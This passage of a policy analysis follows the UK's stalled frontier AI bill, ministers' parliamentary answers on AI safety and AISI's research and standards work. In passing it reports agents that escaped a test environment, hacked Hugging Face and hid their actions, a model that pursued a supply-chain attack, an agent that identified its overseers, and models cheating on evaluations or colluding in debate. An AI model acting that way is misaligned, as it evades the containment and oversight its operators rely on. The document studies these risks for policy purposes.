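Research on guarantees could have helped with the last condition. To be confident that a measure reduces a risk, a government needs to estimate the risk with and without it, and a proved bound would be one way to do that. But the government did not make that connection in its case for binding measures. There it suggested duties of risk management, corporate governance, transparency about training data, and action against misuse and unfair bias. It also noted growing agreement that developers and governments should explore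 testing before release. It published questions for further work on which risks to address, which models to cover, which duties to impose and how to enforce them, but not on what evidence would show that a developer had complied.

The response was more explicit about the limits of testing. AISI would not use its evaluations to designate any system as "safe", because it was unclear whether the available techniques could justify doing so. Dalrymple started from much the same problem when he designed Safeguarded AI. A government that accepted this problem could look for better techniques or write a law that didn't depend on anyone declaring a model safe. ARIA began funding the search for better techniques in 2024. Labour's promises, as far as their contents are known, took the second approach and focused on getting information from the companies.

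### What Labour promised

Labour published its first version of the plan on the day the Bletchley summit closed. Lloyd reported that a Labour government would require companies to notify it before training models above a certain level of capability, and to carry out safety tests with independent oversight. The law firm Bird & Bird reports in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* that in February 2024 Kyle, then in opposition, spoke of a statutory code that would require companies to share information about their testing.

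By June, Kyle was describing a lighter duty. *Labour promises to get tougher on AI safety* (Davies, 2024) reported that he told London Tech Week that Labour would put AISI on a statutory footing and require frontier developers to release their safety data. He wanted to keep the standards of the existing voluntary code and make sure that new companies followed them too. He did not mention independent oversight in the remarks Davies quoted. Without it, companies would have designed their own tests, and a company that did little testing would have had little data to release. Neither version required a company to show that its model was safe.

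The manifesto gave no more detail. Computer Weekly quoted its promise to ensure the safe development and use of AI through "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models".

After Labour won the election, the promise became vaguer. Many people expected an AI bill in the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, in which the monarch read out the government's plans for new laws. The UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024) names planned laws in brackets, such as the Employment Rights Bill, but names none beside the sentence on AI. The government would only "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers. GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer* reported that ministers had pulled the bill at the last minute for undisclosed reasons. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *What did the UK King's Speech contain for business?* suggested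 that either the legislation was not ready or the government wanted to consult further on unresolved questions.

Kyle's written statement of 26 July is the fullest official description of the bill. In it, DSIT promised requirements on the few companies developing the most powerful models, no new rules for people who use AI, and a permanent statutory remit for AISI. The law would focus on "the AI systems of tomorrow and not today". DSIT said it would "shortly" begin a consultation.

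Kyle used the phrase about tomorrow's systems while reassuring companies that the law would be narrow. The phrase is still the best support in any of these texts for reading the bill as groundwork for guarantees. A law written for future models could have left room for kinds of evidence that did not yet exist, and ARIA had just begun a programme to produce such evidence. But Kyle did not mention ARIA's research, and he left open whether "requirements" meant tests, a safety case or something stricter. His statement is so short that we can infer little from the fact that he did not mention proof.

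### What the bill would reportedly have contained

On 12 September 2024 the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, published a joint paper on the bill, *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*. Nitarshan Rajkumar, a co-author, had been a senior adviser to the technology secretary, and the contributors included staff of Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. Citing press reports, the paper said the bill was meant to make the companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body. Taylor Wessing's *UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech* mentions persistent rumours that the Conservatives had also been preparing a law to make the commitments compulsory.

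Sixteen companies had made the most relevant commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. They promised to assess the risks of their models throughout the models' lives, set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how their safeguards would keep risks within those thresholds, and decide in advance what to do if a model exceeded them. A company that did all this in writing would have produced something close to a safety case. Of the duties that ministers or journalists connected with the bill, a duty to keep these commitments gave companies the most scope to use a proof, which could have supported a claim that a risk stayed within its threshold.

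Whether compliance could be proved mathematically would have depended on how the threshold was worded. Suppose a company promised never to release a model that gives a novice "serious help" in making a biological weapon. Evaluators can test this by giving novices a harmless substitute task and comparing those who have the model with those who don't, but a proof would first need a mathematical definition of "serious help". If the company promised instead that its model would never run outside a particular secure computer system, engineers could express much of that requirement mathematically and try to prove that the system meets it.

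The institute's paper warned that some commitments would be hard to turn into legal duties, and advised against writing any existing set into an Act. Companies had signed several overlapping sets, and there was no agreed way to evaluate advanced models.

Early in 2025, press reports described a different duty, under which companies would have to give British regulators their large language models for testing. The main evidence would still have been test results, but the state would have produced them. This would have improved on Kyle's June 2024 version, because a company could not have left out an embarrassing test.

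The kind of access would have mattered too, because a bill that guaranteed only prompting would have helped AISI's testers but been almost useless to anyone trying to prove something about the network. An evaluator can send prompts to a model through the company's servers without seeing its weights, the numbers that determine what the network does, but formally verifying the network requires them. The Tony Blair Institute paper recognised that some evaluations require more than prompting, but called for a clear justification for any request to see weights or training data, partly because other governments might demand the same.

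### Two years of delay

The institute's paper suggested introducing the bill in early 2025, after the American election but before the EU finished its code of practice for general-purpose AI in April. In its January 2025 reply to recommendation 23 of Clifford's plan, DSIT again promised to consult, this time by the spring.

Donald Trump returned to office a week after that promise. Press reports said that ministers had decided not to publish the bill before the summer to please his administration, though the government did not give this as an official reason. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons technology committee, urged ministers to bring the bill forward, warning that they risked ignoring concerns about AI safety.

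The bill had not appeared by the end of spring. About a year after Kyle's speech at London Tech Week, the PoliticsHome opinion piece *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* recalled his remarks there and quoted his view that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic and "must be avoided at all costs". Kyle moved to another job in September 2025. DSIT's progress report in January 2026 did not mention the consultation.

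By March 2026 the government was defending the lack of a law. Hersey (2026), in *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern*, reported that the AI minister thought AISI did not need additional statutory powers and that the government could regulate quickly if things went wrong. This was a retreat from the government's position in July 2024, though perhaps a smaller one than it looks, because Kyle's statement had promised only a statutory footing, which can protect an institute from abolition without giving it any power over companies.

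Regulating quickly after an accident might work for a reporting duty or a temporary ban, but not for mathematical guarantees. Before a company could comply with a rule requiring such a guarantee, researchers would need a method that worked on its system, someone would have to agree the specification and the world model, and a regulator would need people who could judge both. The MoD had its own formal methods researchers before it issued its 1991 standard, and its suppliers still struggled. A minister who expected to rely on proofs would therefore have had reason to prepare the law early, even if its duties took effect years later.

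The King's Speech of 2026 opened a new session of Parliament, but no frontier AI bill had followed by October. The Guardian reported in September that work on compulsory testing before release had lapsed during Starmer's last months in office, before Burnham abolished DSIT. If that is right, abolishing the department did not end the bill, though it dispersed the officials who might have revived it.

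The new government did not rule out a law. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to a select committee that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". But at that autumn's Labour Party conference he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", as Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

Journalists attributed the bill's delay to relations with Washington, lawyers to unfinished drafting, and the AI minister to a lack of need. These reasons suggest that the government was not waiting for provable safety to mature. If it had been, ministers could have said that the methods were not ready and that ARIA was working on them. None of the reasons that ministers gave or journalists reported resembles this. Ministers don't always give their real reasons, but this one would not have embarrassed them, so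 they had little reason to hide it.

### A clause that could have admitted proof

The proposals differ in how much use a company could have made of a proof.

| Possible duty | Where it came from | What a company would supply | What a proof could contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the government before training a powerful model | Labour in opposition, November 2023 | A notice | Nothing, since there is no trained model to verify |
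| Release safety data | Kyle's speech, June 2024 | Test results | One more item of data |
| Keep risks within stated thresholds | Voluntary commitments that the bill would reportedly have made binding | Something close to a safety case | Support for particular claims |
| Hand over models for testing | Press reports, early 2025 | The model | Little, because the state would test the model anyway |
| Follow standards or best practice from AISI | Tony Blair Institute paper, September 2024 | Whatever the standard asked for | Full compliance, if the standard accepted proof |

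The last duty is the most promising, and an invented clause shows how it might have worked:

1. A developer must keep the risk of a specified harm from its model below a limit set in regulations.
2. A developer that meets a standard published by AISI is presumed to have done so.
3. A standard may accept test results, a safety case, or a proof certificate that passes a checker approved by AISI.

The numerical limit would give a verifier a figure to compare its bound with, which the draft safety principles for self-driving cars do not provide. The presumption would work the way designated standards do for ordinary products. The third part would let a company use proof without requiring it. If the government had published a draft like this, guarantees would have reached the fourth level of the scale, meaning they were planned as a way to show compliance. Without the third part, a company might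 still have submitted a proof, but only as one optional technique among many.

The institute's paper proposed much of this. Under its proposal, the Act would cover only well-resourced developers and leave technical details, including disputed ones such as which models to cover, to expert bodies. (The EU uses a threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations in training, a US executive order used 10²⁶, and a Californian bill used a training cost of $100 million.) AISI would mainly develop the standards needed for assessment and enforcement. As a first step, the law could require developers to follow emerging best practice from AISI and similar bodies abroad. But the paper specified best practice in "model testing and evaluation", and its main text does not propose proof as a way to comply. It does link to AISI's work on safety cases where it discusses engineering practices for developing advanced AI.

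The consultation that Kyle promised would have been a natural occasion to ask whether companies should be able to comply by proof.

### Objections to the clause

The institute's paper opposed making AISI a regulator, because developers cooperate with it as a trusted technical body and might stop if it could punish them. The invented clause would partly make it one, since companies' compliance would be judged against AISI's standards. The paper proposed that AISI write standards and report publicly on compliance, while ministers or another regulator imposed the penalties. That division would work equally well for proofs, although a company that failed might see little difference between AISI penalising it and another body doing so on the basis of AISI's standards.

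A more serious problem for proof is that safety is not a property of a model in isolation. According to the paper, many risks depend on the system a model is part of, who uses it and for what. A proof about the network alone would not cover these factors. ARIA's definition of a guarantee addresses this by requiring a world model, but a world model for a chatbot would have to include its users.

If regulations allowed a model to give dangerous instructions in at most one conversation in a million, then by the rule for failure-free testing, a company would need about three million randomly chosen conversations without a failure to show compliance with 95% confidence. A large developer could afford that. But at 100 million conversations a day, a model exactly at the limit would still fail 100 times a day, and people seeking such instructions don't choose their prompts at random. A proof that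 covered every possible prompt would be far better evidence, but in 2025 nobody could write the specification it would need, so chatbot developers could not have used the proof route in practice.

The proof route could have been useful for the software around a model. Rough describes an incident in the summer of 2026 in which agents running on an OpenAI model escaped their testing environment during an internal evaluation, reached the internet, hacked into the machine learning company Hugging Face and took steps to hide what they had done. A specification for a testing environment can be as short as "no program inside it may open a connection to the outside". Engineers have proved comparable properties of conventional software, and proving this one would not require understanding the model. The proof would still assume that staff had configured the environment correctly and that the hardware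 behaved as described. A containment standard would have been a sensible place to try the proof route, but no reported version of the bill included one.

Britain's limited leverage is an objection to almost any version of the bill. Companies develop most frontier AI elsewhere, and the institute's paper argued that fines have little effect on them and that keeping a model out of only Britain does little for safety. Reynolds similarly warned in December 2026 that Britain could lose access to models developed overseas if it legislated for compulsory testing, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

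To avoid duplication, the institute's paper suggested that Britain need not repeat safety tests done in another country that had signed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. Proof has an advantage over testing here, because British officials would have to trust the foreign testers' results but could run the checker on a proof certificate themselves. If the cryptographic methods that Dalrymple described became practical, a company might not even have to reveal its weights, which would reduce the fear of leaks. The countries would still have to agree on the specification and the world model, and that could take longer than agreeing on a set of tests.

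A government that wanted to use ARIA's results could have coordinated the timetables of the frontier AI bill and ARIA's programme. The institute's paper presented the automated vehicles legislation as a model for the bill because it combined clear aims with flexible implementation. That Act became law in May 2024, and the draft safety principles followed about 25 months later. If Parliament had passed a frontier AI Act at the end of 2025 and officials had worked at the same pace, the first draft standards would have appeared in early 2028, a few months after the planned end of ARIA's programme in late 2027. Kyle's statement of July 2024 set no such joint timetable, and there was still no bill by the end of Starmer's government.

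## Ministers' answers in Parliament on proof of safety

MPs and peers had no frontier AI bill to debate, so they had to ask ministers directly how anyone would know that an advanced AI system is safe. Between November 2023 and July 2026, Conservative and Labour ministers gave much the same answer, which was that AISI tests the most powerful models with the companies' cooperation and existing regulators deal with AI where people use it. No minister mentioned formal verification, Safeguarded AI or mathematical guarantees in the debates, hearings and written answers discussed here. Web searches found no minister using those terms elsewhere in the parliamentary record, though they could have missed a mention.

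### Evidence before law

*Large language models* (2023), a transcript from the Lords Communications and Digital Select Committee's inquiry, records the evidence that Viscount Camrose, the Conservative minister for AI, gave on 28 November 2023. The Bishop of Leeds asked him about mandatory safety tests for high-risk models and standard practices for auditing them. Camrose replied that the government did not object in principle to legislating but first wanted knowledge and evidence, which he said did not yet exist anywhere in the world for frontier AI. Meanwhile, the government would rely on the largest companies' voluntary agreement to hand over their models for evaluation.

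The bishop also asked what powers regulators had to require tests before release or set the standards for them. Camrose said this depended on the sector, and admitted he was speculating slightly.

Of all the ministers' answers, this one best fits the view that the research is groundwork for regulation. Camrose described the state first paying to understand the technology and then regulating it, and he suspected that binding requirements would "inevitably" come. But he didn't say what finding would justify a law, or what companies would have to show under it.

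Labour ministers at first promised a law. On 8 July 2025 Feryal Clark, a technology minister, told an MP who wanted compulsory testing before deployment that the government "will bring forward AI legislation", and pointed to AISI's tests (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). By October, ministers' answers no longer included that promise. When an MP asked the government to assess how compulsory testing would affect the risk to the public, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister since September, replied that AISI evaluated models voluntarily and had found their capabilities rising (republished by Parallel Parliament). He gave no assessment of compulsory testing.

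In April 2026 another MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan's answer, also on Parallel Parliament, cited regulation at the point of use and changes made before deployment because of AISI's findings. He did not address assessment before development.

Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, offered an alternative to waiting for evidence when he opened a Lords debate on superintelligent AI on 29 January 2026 (text republished by Westminster Brief). He repeated Baroness Harding's point that the Warnock committee proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos before anyone could break it, since scientists could then keep embryos alive for only two days. Ministers could similarly have announced that developers would one day have to supply guarantees, and let researchers work towards them.

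The comparison with the 14-day rule is imperfect. A laboratory can obey that rule by ending an experiment, and an inspector can check by counting the days. A developer required to prove that a frontier model is safe would need a method that doesn't yet exist, so the requirement would in effect ban release until someone found one. Hunt might have accepted that, since he was asking for an international moratorium on superintelligence, but a government that wanted companies to bring their models to Britain would have objected strongly.

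### What access to a model establishes

Narayan gave his fullest defence of voluntary testing on 8 July 2026, in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). The Liberal Democrat MP Charlie Maynard pointed out that AISI had no legal authority to make companies hand over models before release and asked whether that was satisfactory.

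Narayan answered that, as far as he knew, no country outside the United States had obtained access to models before deployment by passing a law. He said Britain was the only country outside the United States that could evaluate the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. It had this access because of "capability, not statute", he said, and anyone proposing a different mechanism would have to show that it worked better. He did not rule out giving AISI a statutory footing later.

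Maynard then questioned the quality of the tests, saying that AISI had been unable to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that it had only interim results, from a shortened testing period, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models, and offered to send the committee more detail. He agreed with Maynard that Britain couldn't stop a model from being released.

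Narayan made a reasonable case for keeping the access, but access only makes it possible to collect evidence. He didn't say how much testing is enough, or what result would lead the government to call a model unsafe. Without those answers, an MP could not tell whether a long test should inspire more confidence than a short one.

The access was also less secure than it sounded. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model for British testing in September 2026. In 2023 the bishop had asked Camrose what would happen if companies declined to follow the government's safety suggestions. Camrose answered that if they were breaking no existing rule, their refusal would itself be evidence that the government needed to regulate quickly.

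Ministers' other main answer is that AI should be regulated at the point of use. This suits proof rather well, because it deals with narrow systems such as the battery controller, and a minister could have said that guarantees might be required for those systems first. In the Westminster Hall debate of 10 December 2025, Narayan defended the approach by saying that the risk arises at the point of use and that action is most feasible there. He named data protection, equality and competition law among the rules that already apply, none of which requires a proof.

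### Doubts about testing

Parallel Parliament (2025) has the transcript of that debate, held in Westminster Hall, a second chamber where MPs can debate a topic but not vote on it. The independent MP Iqbal Mohamed opened by calling for an AI bill. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, wanted the bill to require frontier models to be evaluated before release. But Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat, questioned whether testing would work at all. Conventional software tests feed in known data and compare the result with an expected answer. Wrigley argued that this method "cannot be relied on" for AI, because the same question can produce different answers.

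He had a point, but randomness is the easier part of the problem. A typical chatbot calculates a probability for each possible next word and picks one at random. If a prompt produces a dangerous answer one time in 50, a single test will miss it 98% of the time, but 150 repeated tests will all miss it only about 5% of the time. Testers can deal with randomness by repeating each test, but that doesn't help with prompts nobody has thought to try. Randomness doesn't rule out a proof either, because a proof can guarantee an upper limit on the probability of a dangerous answer.

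Wrigley concluded that Parliament should regulate how people use AI, not the technology itself. He did not ask for proof of safety. In a reply that Parallel Parliament also republished, Narayan endorsed his conclusion because it matched government policy, but did not address the criticism of testing.

Mark Sewards, a Labour MP, described a small experiment that illustrates the trade-off between a system's predictability and its usefulness. In August 2025 a start-up in his constituency built "AI Mark", a chatbot with his voice and policy positions. With loose restrictions it was fun to talk to and wrote dating profiles on request, but people could make it say untrue things. Before releasing it to the public, Sewards restricted it to key phrases and material he had supplied. That made it safer and, in his words, "significantly less useful". He shut it down in December.

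The restricted version would also have been much easier to verify. If a chatbot chooses from a fixed list of replies, a person can read the whole list and an engineer can prove the program never outputs anything else. But few people would pay for such a chatbot. ARIA's cancelled machine learning work was meant to overcome this objection. Sewards asked Narayan how the government would give businesses room to experiment. Narayan pointed to a proposed sandbox, the AI Growth Lab, but did not mention ARIA's research or say what evidence a company would bring to a trial.

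### The closest anyone came to asking for proof

In June 2025, an MP asked in a written question whether ministers would legislate to set standards for both the testing and the verification of "non-deterministic AI systems". In her answer, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Clark said that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI and that the government would consult on proposals for the most powerful systems. She did not use the words "testing" or "verification". The MP may have meant verification loosely, as any independent check, but the question gave officials an obvious chance to mention formal methods or ARIA's programme.

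Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, went further in the Lords debate of January 2026. He listed the proposals of the campaign group ControlAI, which included "requiring safety demonstrations before deployment" and licensing advanced AI. Requiring such demonstrations would reverse the burden of proof. AISI currently looks for dangers in models that companies are free to release anyway, whereas under the proposal a company would have to show that its model was safe before releasing it. The company could use a mathematical proof, a safety case or a large set of test results, so the proposal reaches the third level of the five-level scale at most. Another peer, Lord Tarassenko, wanted the government to consult on compelling companies to open their models for testing.

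Baroness Lloyd, who replied for the government, took up neither suggestion directly. Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records her saying that AISI had tested more than 30 models through close collaboration with the companies, and that "we think this is the best way to proceed". She could not speculate about legislation. She mentioned AISI's research into how to build reliable AI aligned with human values, and a £15 million fund for similar work outside the institute. This was the closest a minister came to discussing guarantees, but she was describing state-funded research whose results companies have no duty to use.

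The word "proven" occurs once, in the Westminster Hall debate, where Narayan said that the assurance roadmap and the £11 million fund would support AI products "that are proven to be safe for sale and use". He was almost certainly using the word in its everyday sense, because the roadmap doesn't mention formal verification and the fund had not yet opened. Even so, his wording went further than that of the previous government, which said in 2024 that AISI would not call any system "safe" on the strength of its evaluations.

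Narayan also named ARIA once, at the end of the July 2026 hearing, when the committee's chair asked for his advice to the next prime minister. He listed it with AISI, the Sovereign AI Fund and the AI Economics Institute as examples of what a capable state can build, but did not mention its work on safety. Earlier in the hearing, he had argued that Britain could no longer hope to contain dangerous models and would have to make society more resilient to them. Ammann had described much the same purpose for Safeguarded AI two months before, and Narayan could have cited the programme's verified software for critical systems as an example of how to build that resilience.

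MPs rarely made the connection either. Onwurah raised both subjects in a September 2026 letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked how confident the government was in developers' safety evaluations after the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. Her questions about ARIA concerned Clifford, who planned to stay on as its chair while taking a lobbying job at Anthropic. She did not ask whether ARIA's research could provide better evidence than the evaluations she doubted.

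A decade before MPs began asking ministers about frontier AI, Parliament had shown more interest in proof for ordinary software. In 2013 the Home Affairs Committee recommended that software for key infrastructure be "provably secure", according to the World Economic Forum's *Why do computer programs have bugs?* (2014). That June, Martyn Thomas, who founded Praxis, the company behind SHOLIS, gave another committee the main argument for proof, which is that even "heroic amounts of testing" would not give a high degree of confidence.

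### How officials shape the answers

Officials draft ministers' written answers and brief them for debates, so what ministers say can be repetitive. Baroness Lloyd's November 2025 answer to a peer about robust testing and suicide prevention, on Parallel Parliament, has four sentences about AISI that reappear word for word in Narayan's April 2026 answer on offensive capabilities. Ministers also gave the number of models tested as "over 30" or "more than 30" in October, November, December, January and April, so these five answers are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

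Even if the government had been privately planning to require guarantees, these answers would probably have looked much the same. Ministers avoid announcing policy in reply to a backbencher, and a minister closing a debate has only a few minutes to respond to a dozen speakers. In Westminster Hall, Narayan turned down an interruption because he had about two minutes left. The answers also do not cover everything ministers said, since Narayan appeared before the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026, according to a UK Parliament transcript.

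Ministers seem to have left out Safeguarded AI, an existing ARIA programme, because the officials who wrote about AI safety for them did not think of ARIA's work on proof as part of their policy. A reluctance to make new promises doesn't explain the omission, since ministers filled their answers with things the government was already paying for, from data centres to the £15 million alignment fund. Safeguarded AI was public and had almost four times that fund's budget, and mentioning it would not have committed anyone to a rule. ARIA's independence may instead have kept the programme out of the briefing notes, although Narayan still claimed credit for the agency in July.

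## The AI Security Institute's alignment funding and technical standards

Ministers could leave ARIA out of their answers because they didn't direct its work, but the AI Security Institute (AISI) was part of their own department. AISI describes itself as a directorate of DSIT, and it answered to the technology secretary until it moved to the Cabinet Office in 2026. It has also funded research into mathematical guarantees, so that research was never confined to an arm's-length agency.

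### The Alignment Project

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as the people responsible for them intend. On 30 July 2025, AISI launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million grant scheme for this research, with partners including Canada's AI safety institute, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and ARIA. By 19 February 2026, more partners had joined, and AISI had chosen a first group of 60 projects and put total funding at £27 million. That would average £450,000 per project if all of it went to those 60. The total is a little under half the budget of Safeguarded AI, and only part of the research the Alignment Project funds aims at proof.

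The research agenda covers fields from cognitive science to cryptography. Some of the work is experimental, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. Complexity theory and learning theory are closer to provable AI safety because their results are theorems. These theorems usually concern a method of supervising or training AI, whereas ARIA's gatekeeper was meant to require a proof about a particular controller.

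### A guarantee from complexity theory

Complexity theory studies how much computation a problem needs, and how much easier it can be to check an answer than to find one. This matters for alignment because people will have to supervise AI systems whose work is too long for them to check. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, helped devise a possible solution called debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

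Suppose a grid operator asks an AI how much energy 1,048,576 home batteries could release, and the AI gives a total. Nobody has time to add up a million entries. A second AI disputes the total, so the first must give a separate total for each half of the list. The second AI picks the half whose total it disputes, and the first divides that half in the same way. After 20 rounds, one battery is left, and a judge looks up its entry.

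If the original total was wrong, either the two halves don't add up to it, which the judge can see at once, or at least one half is also wrong. The same holds in every later round, so an honest challenger can always lead the judge to a false entry, and the judge needs only 20 additions and one lookup to catch the lie.

The guarantee depends on the challenger being able to identify which half is wrong. That is easy with a sum, because the challenger can do the addition itself. In a long argument about biology, a dishonest system might hide the flaw so well that neither AI can find it. The two systems might also cooperate to deceive the judge. Theorists can look for debate rules that make honesty the winning strategy, but only experiments can show whether training produces systems that follow that strategy.

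### A guarantee from learning theory

Learning theory asks how well a system's behaviour on examples predicts its behaviour on new cases. Suppose developers choose one network out of N possible networks, and it makes no mistakes on m random examples. The probability that the training examples allow them to choose a network that fails on more than a fraction ε of new cases is at most

N × (1 − ε)ᵐ.

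To keep this probability below 5%, the developers need about (ln N + 3)/ε examples, where ln is the natural logarithm. A small battery controller might have 1,000 weights of 8 bits each, so N is 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ and ln N is about 5,545. With ε at 1%, the developers need about 555,000 examples, which a simulator could supply. A language model with a billion weights of 16 bits each, far smaller than frontier models, would need more than a trillion examples of acceptable behaviour at the same ε, and it could still fail on one case in a hundred.

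Testing takes much less work once a network exists. If the network handles 300 fresh random cases without a failure, the rule for failure-free testing gives the same 1% limit with 95% confidence. A learning-theory bound is more useful before training, when developers have nothing to test and want to know whether a method is likely to produce a safe system. Researchers have found much tighter bounds than this one for some kinds of system.

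Both the simple bound and the test assume that the new cases resemble the examples, so neither covers an attacker who chooses prompts deliberately.

### What ministers claimed for the research

When Kyle launched the project as technology secretary, he presented it as a way to make AI more reliable and trustworthy, which would lead to growth and better public services. A company could accept those aims without expecting a new legal duty. In a January 2026 reply in the Lords, Baroness Lloyd cited the fund and declined to speculate about legislation.

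Narayan came closer to mentioning standards when AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. Computer Weekly quoted him as saying the government was building "scientific capability inside government" through AISI, and would "raise standards across the sector". He was talking about testing leading systems and working with developers to fix the systems' weaknesses, so he seems to have used "standards" to mean the quality of companies' work. ARIA had used the word just as loosely when it launched Safeguarded AI.

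AISI has also sketched safety cases for models more advanced than today's, and a theorem about debate could serve as evidence in such a case. Neither that work nor the grants impose a duty on companies that receive no money, so the Alignment Project belongs on the second level of the scale (guarantees funded as research).

The lack of any link to a rule is stronger evidence against regulatory groundwork for AISI than it was for ARIA. A minister who wanted to turn ARIA's results into a standard would have had to find another body to do it, whereas AISI's department already had staff who knew both the theory and the companies and could have drafted one. Anthropic's support for the project is weak evidence about regulation, because a company can fund research while opposing a duty to use the results.

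### The speech of 12 October 2026

AISI took on a clearer role in standards after Burnham became prime minister. On 22 September 2026 he committed Britain to working towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with appropriate transparency. Three weeks later, in the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* at Imperial College London, Narayan (2026) said AISI would take "a significant role in shaping our collective understanding of technical standards". Narayan added that AISI would publish an initial view that afternoon of where the government wanted to see progress.

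Narayan compared the present with 1833, when Britain created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors. Earlier laws to protect children in the mills had achieved little, he said, because the state lacked the capability to enforce them. AISI matches the inspectorate in expertise but not in power. The 1833 inspectors could enter mills and enforce legal limits on children's working hours. AISI needs a company's agreement to enter its premises or test its model, and Parliament has set no limit on risk for AISI to check against.

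*Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event* (Carrillo, 2026) reports that Narayan also told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". This is stricter than AISI's practice of looking for problems in models that companies may release anyway. But a sentence in a speech has no legal force, and it leaves developers to judge what "adequately" means, so one might rely on a proved bound and another on a week of testing.

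The rest of the speech was mainly about defending the country. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that the government planned to use frontier AI to strengthen cyber defences, look at stronger legal protections and prepare for serious incidents involving autonomous systems. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", without saying what a law would require.

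### AISI's initial view on standards

AISI's subsequent publication, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), starts from the observation that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing a model. AISI judged that rapid progress had outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk and oversee their systems, and it set out the new practices and controls it considered most urgent. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, described the publication as technical guidance on gaps that appear during training and evaluation.

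AISI presented these practices as a contribution to an industry-wide effort and said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". The resulting best practice "could later inform formal technical standards".

Under those terms, a method that AISI recommends can reach at most the third level of the scale, an optional technique, even if one of the practices calls for formal verification or a proved bound on risk. The phrase "could later inform" does not commit anyone to the mechanisms that the fourth level requires.

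Before any of AISI's practices could become binding, developers would have to agree on it and a body such as BSI would have to turn it into a standard. Ministers would then need a law that let them require the standard or accept it as evidence of compliance. BSI's existing standard on neural network robustness shows that proof methods can be standardised, though robustness is much easier to define than the safety of a frontier model.

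AISI has no power to mandate anything, so its refusal to do so is weaker evidence of government policy than the same words from a minister would be. It also relies on the goodwill of the leading developers for early access to models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that this way of working has been under threat. An institute in that position would probably write gently about requirements even if ministers were planning some.

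AISI's international work on best practice has so far focused on testing. AISI announced in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that a network of ten members, including the United States, Japan and the European Union, had completed its first guidance document. Shared evaluation methods should make one country's test results more useful to another.

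### A possible use for proof in AISI's own laboratory

AISI had recently encountered risks that arise before a model is released. In 2026 it disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission during a routine cyber evaluation. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which tries to reach victims through software or services they rely on. On 1 October AISI reported that it had changed the security of its evaluations and that work remained.

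The institute could require proof without a new law by writing the requirement into its contracts for testing environments, as the Ministry of Defence did for its software in 1991. For example, a supplier might have to prove that no program inside the environment can connect to an address outside an approved list.

People would still have to decide whether the approved list was safe, because the proof would show only that the environment enforced the list correctly. Some evaluations require internet access, and an agent can do harm through a permitted connection, for instance by uploading a malicious program to a site it is allowed to use.

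An agent can also learn more from inside its environment than the designers intended. In April 2026 AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, worked out who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A proof about network connections would not have ruled out any of this. Preventing it would require a second specification covering what information the environment may contain, which is harder to write because details that are harmless on their own can reveal a great deal in combination.

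### The scientific advice available to ministers

Britain commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after the Bletchley summit to give governments a common account of the science. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and AISI coordinated the interim edition of May 2024. The first full edition, in January 2025, concluded that no current method could reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs from general-purpose models. If developers can't reliably prevent known kinds of unsafe output, they are a long way from a proved bound that covers every prompt.

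A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described developers as adopting "defence-in-depth", using several imperfect safeguards together. Bengio saw many opportunities to strengthen existing safeguards and develop new ones. The 2026 edition warned that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which makes good test results less reassuring. In a related problem, AISI detected cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations that July.

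Defence-in-depth can reduce risk considerably, but the size of the reduction depends on whether the safeguards fail independently, which is hard to check. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three, but if the same attacks beat every safeguard, 10% get through. Testers can measure this overlap for attacks they know about, but an attacker will look for one that beats all three. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique that finds such universal attacks against the best-defended systems.

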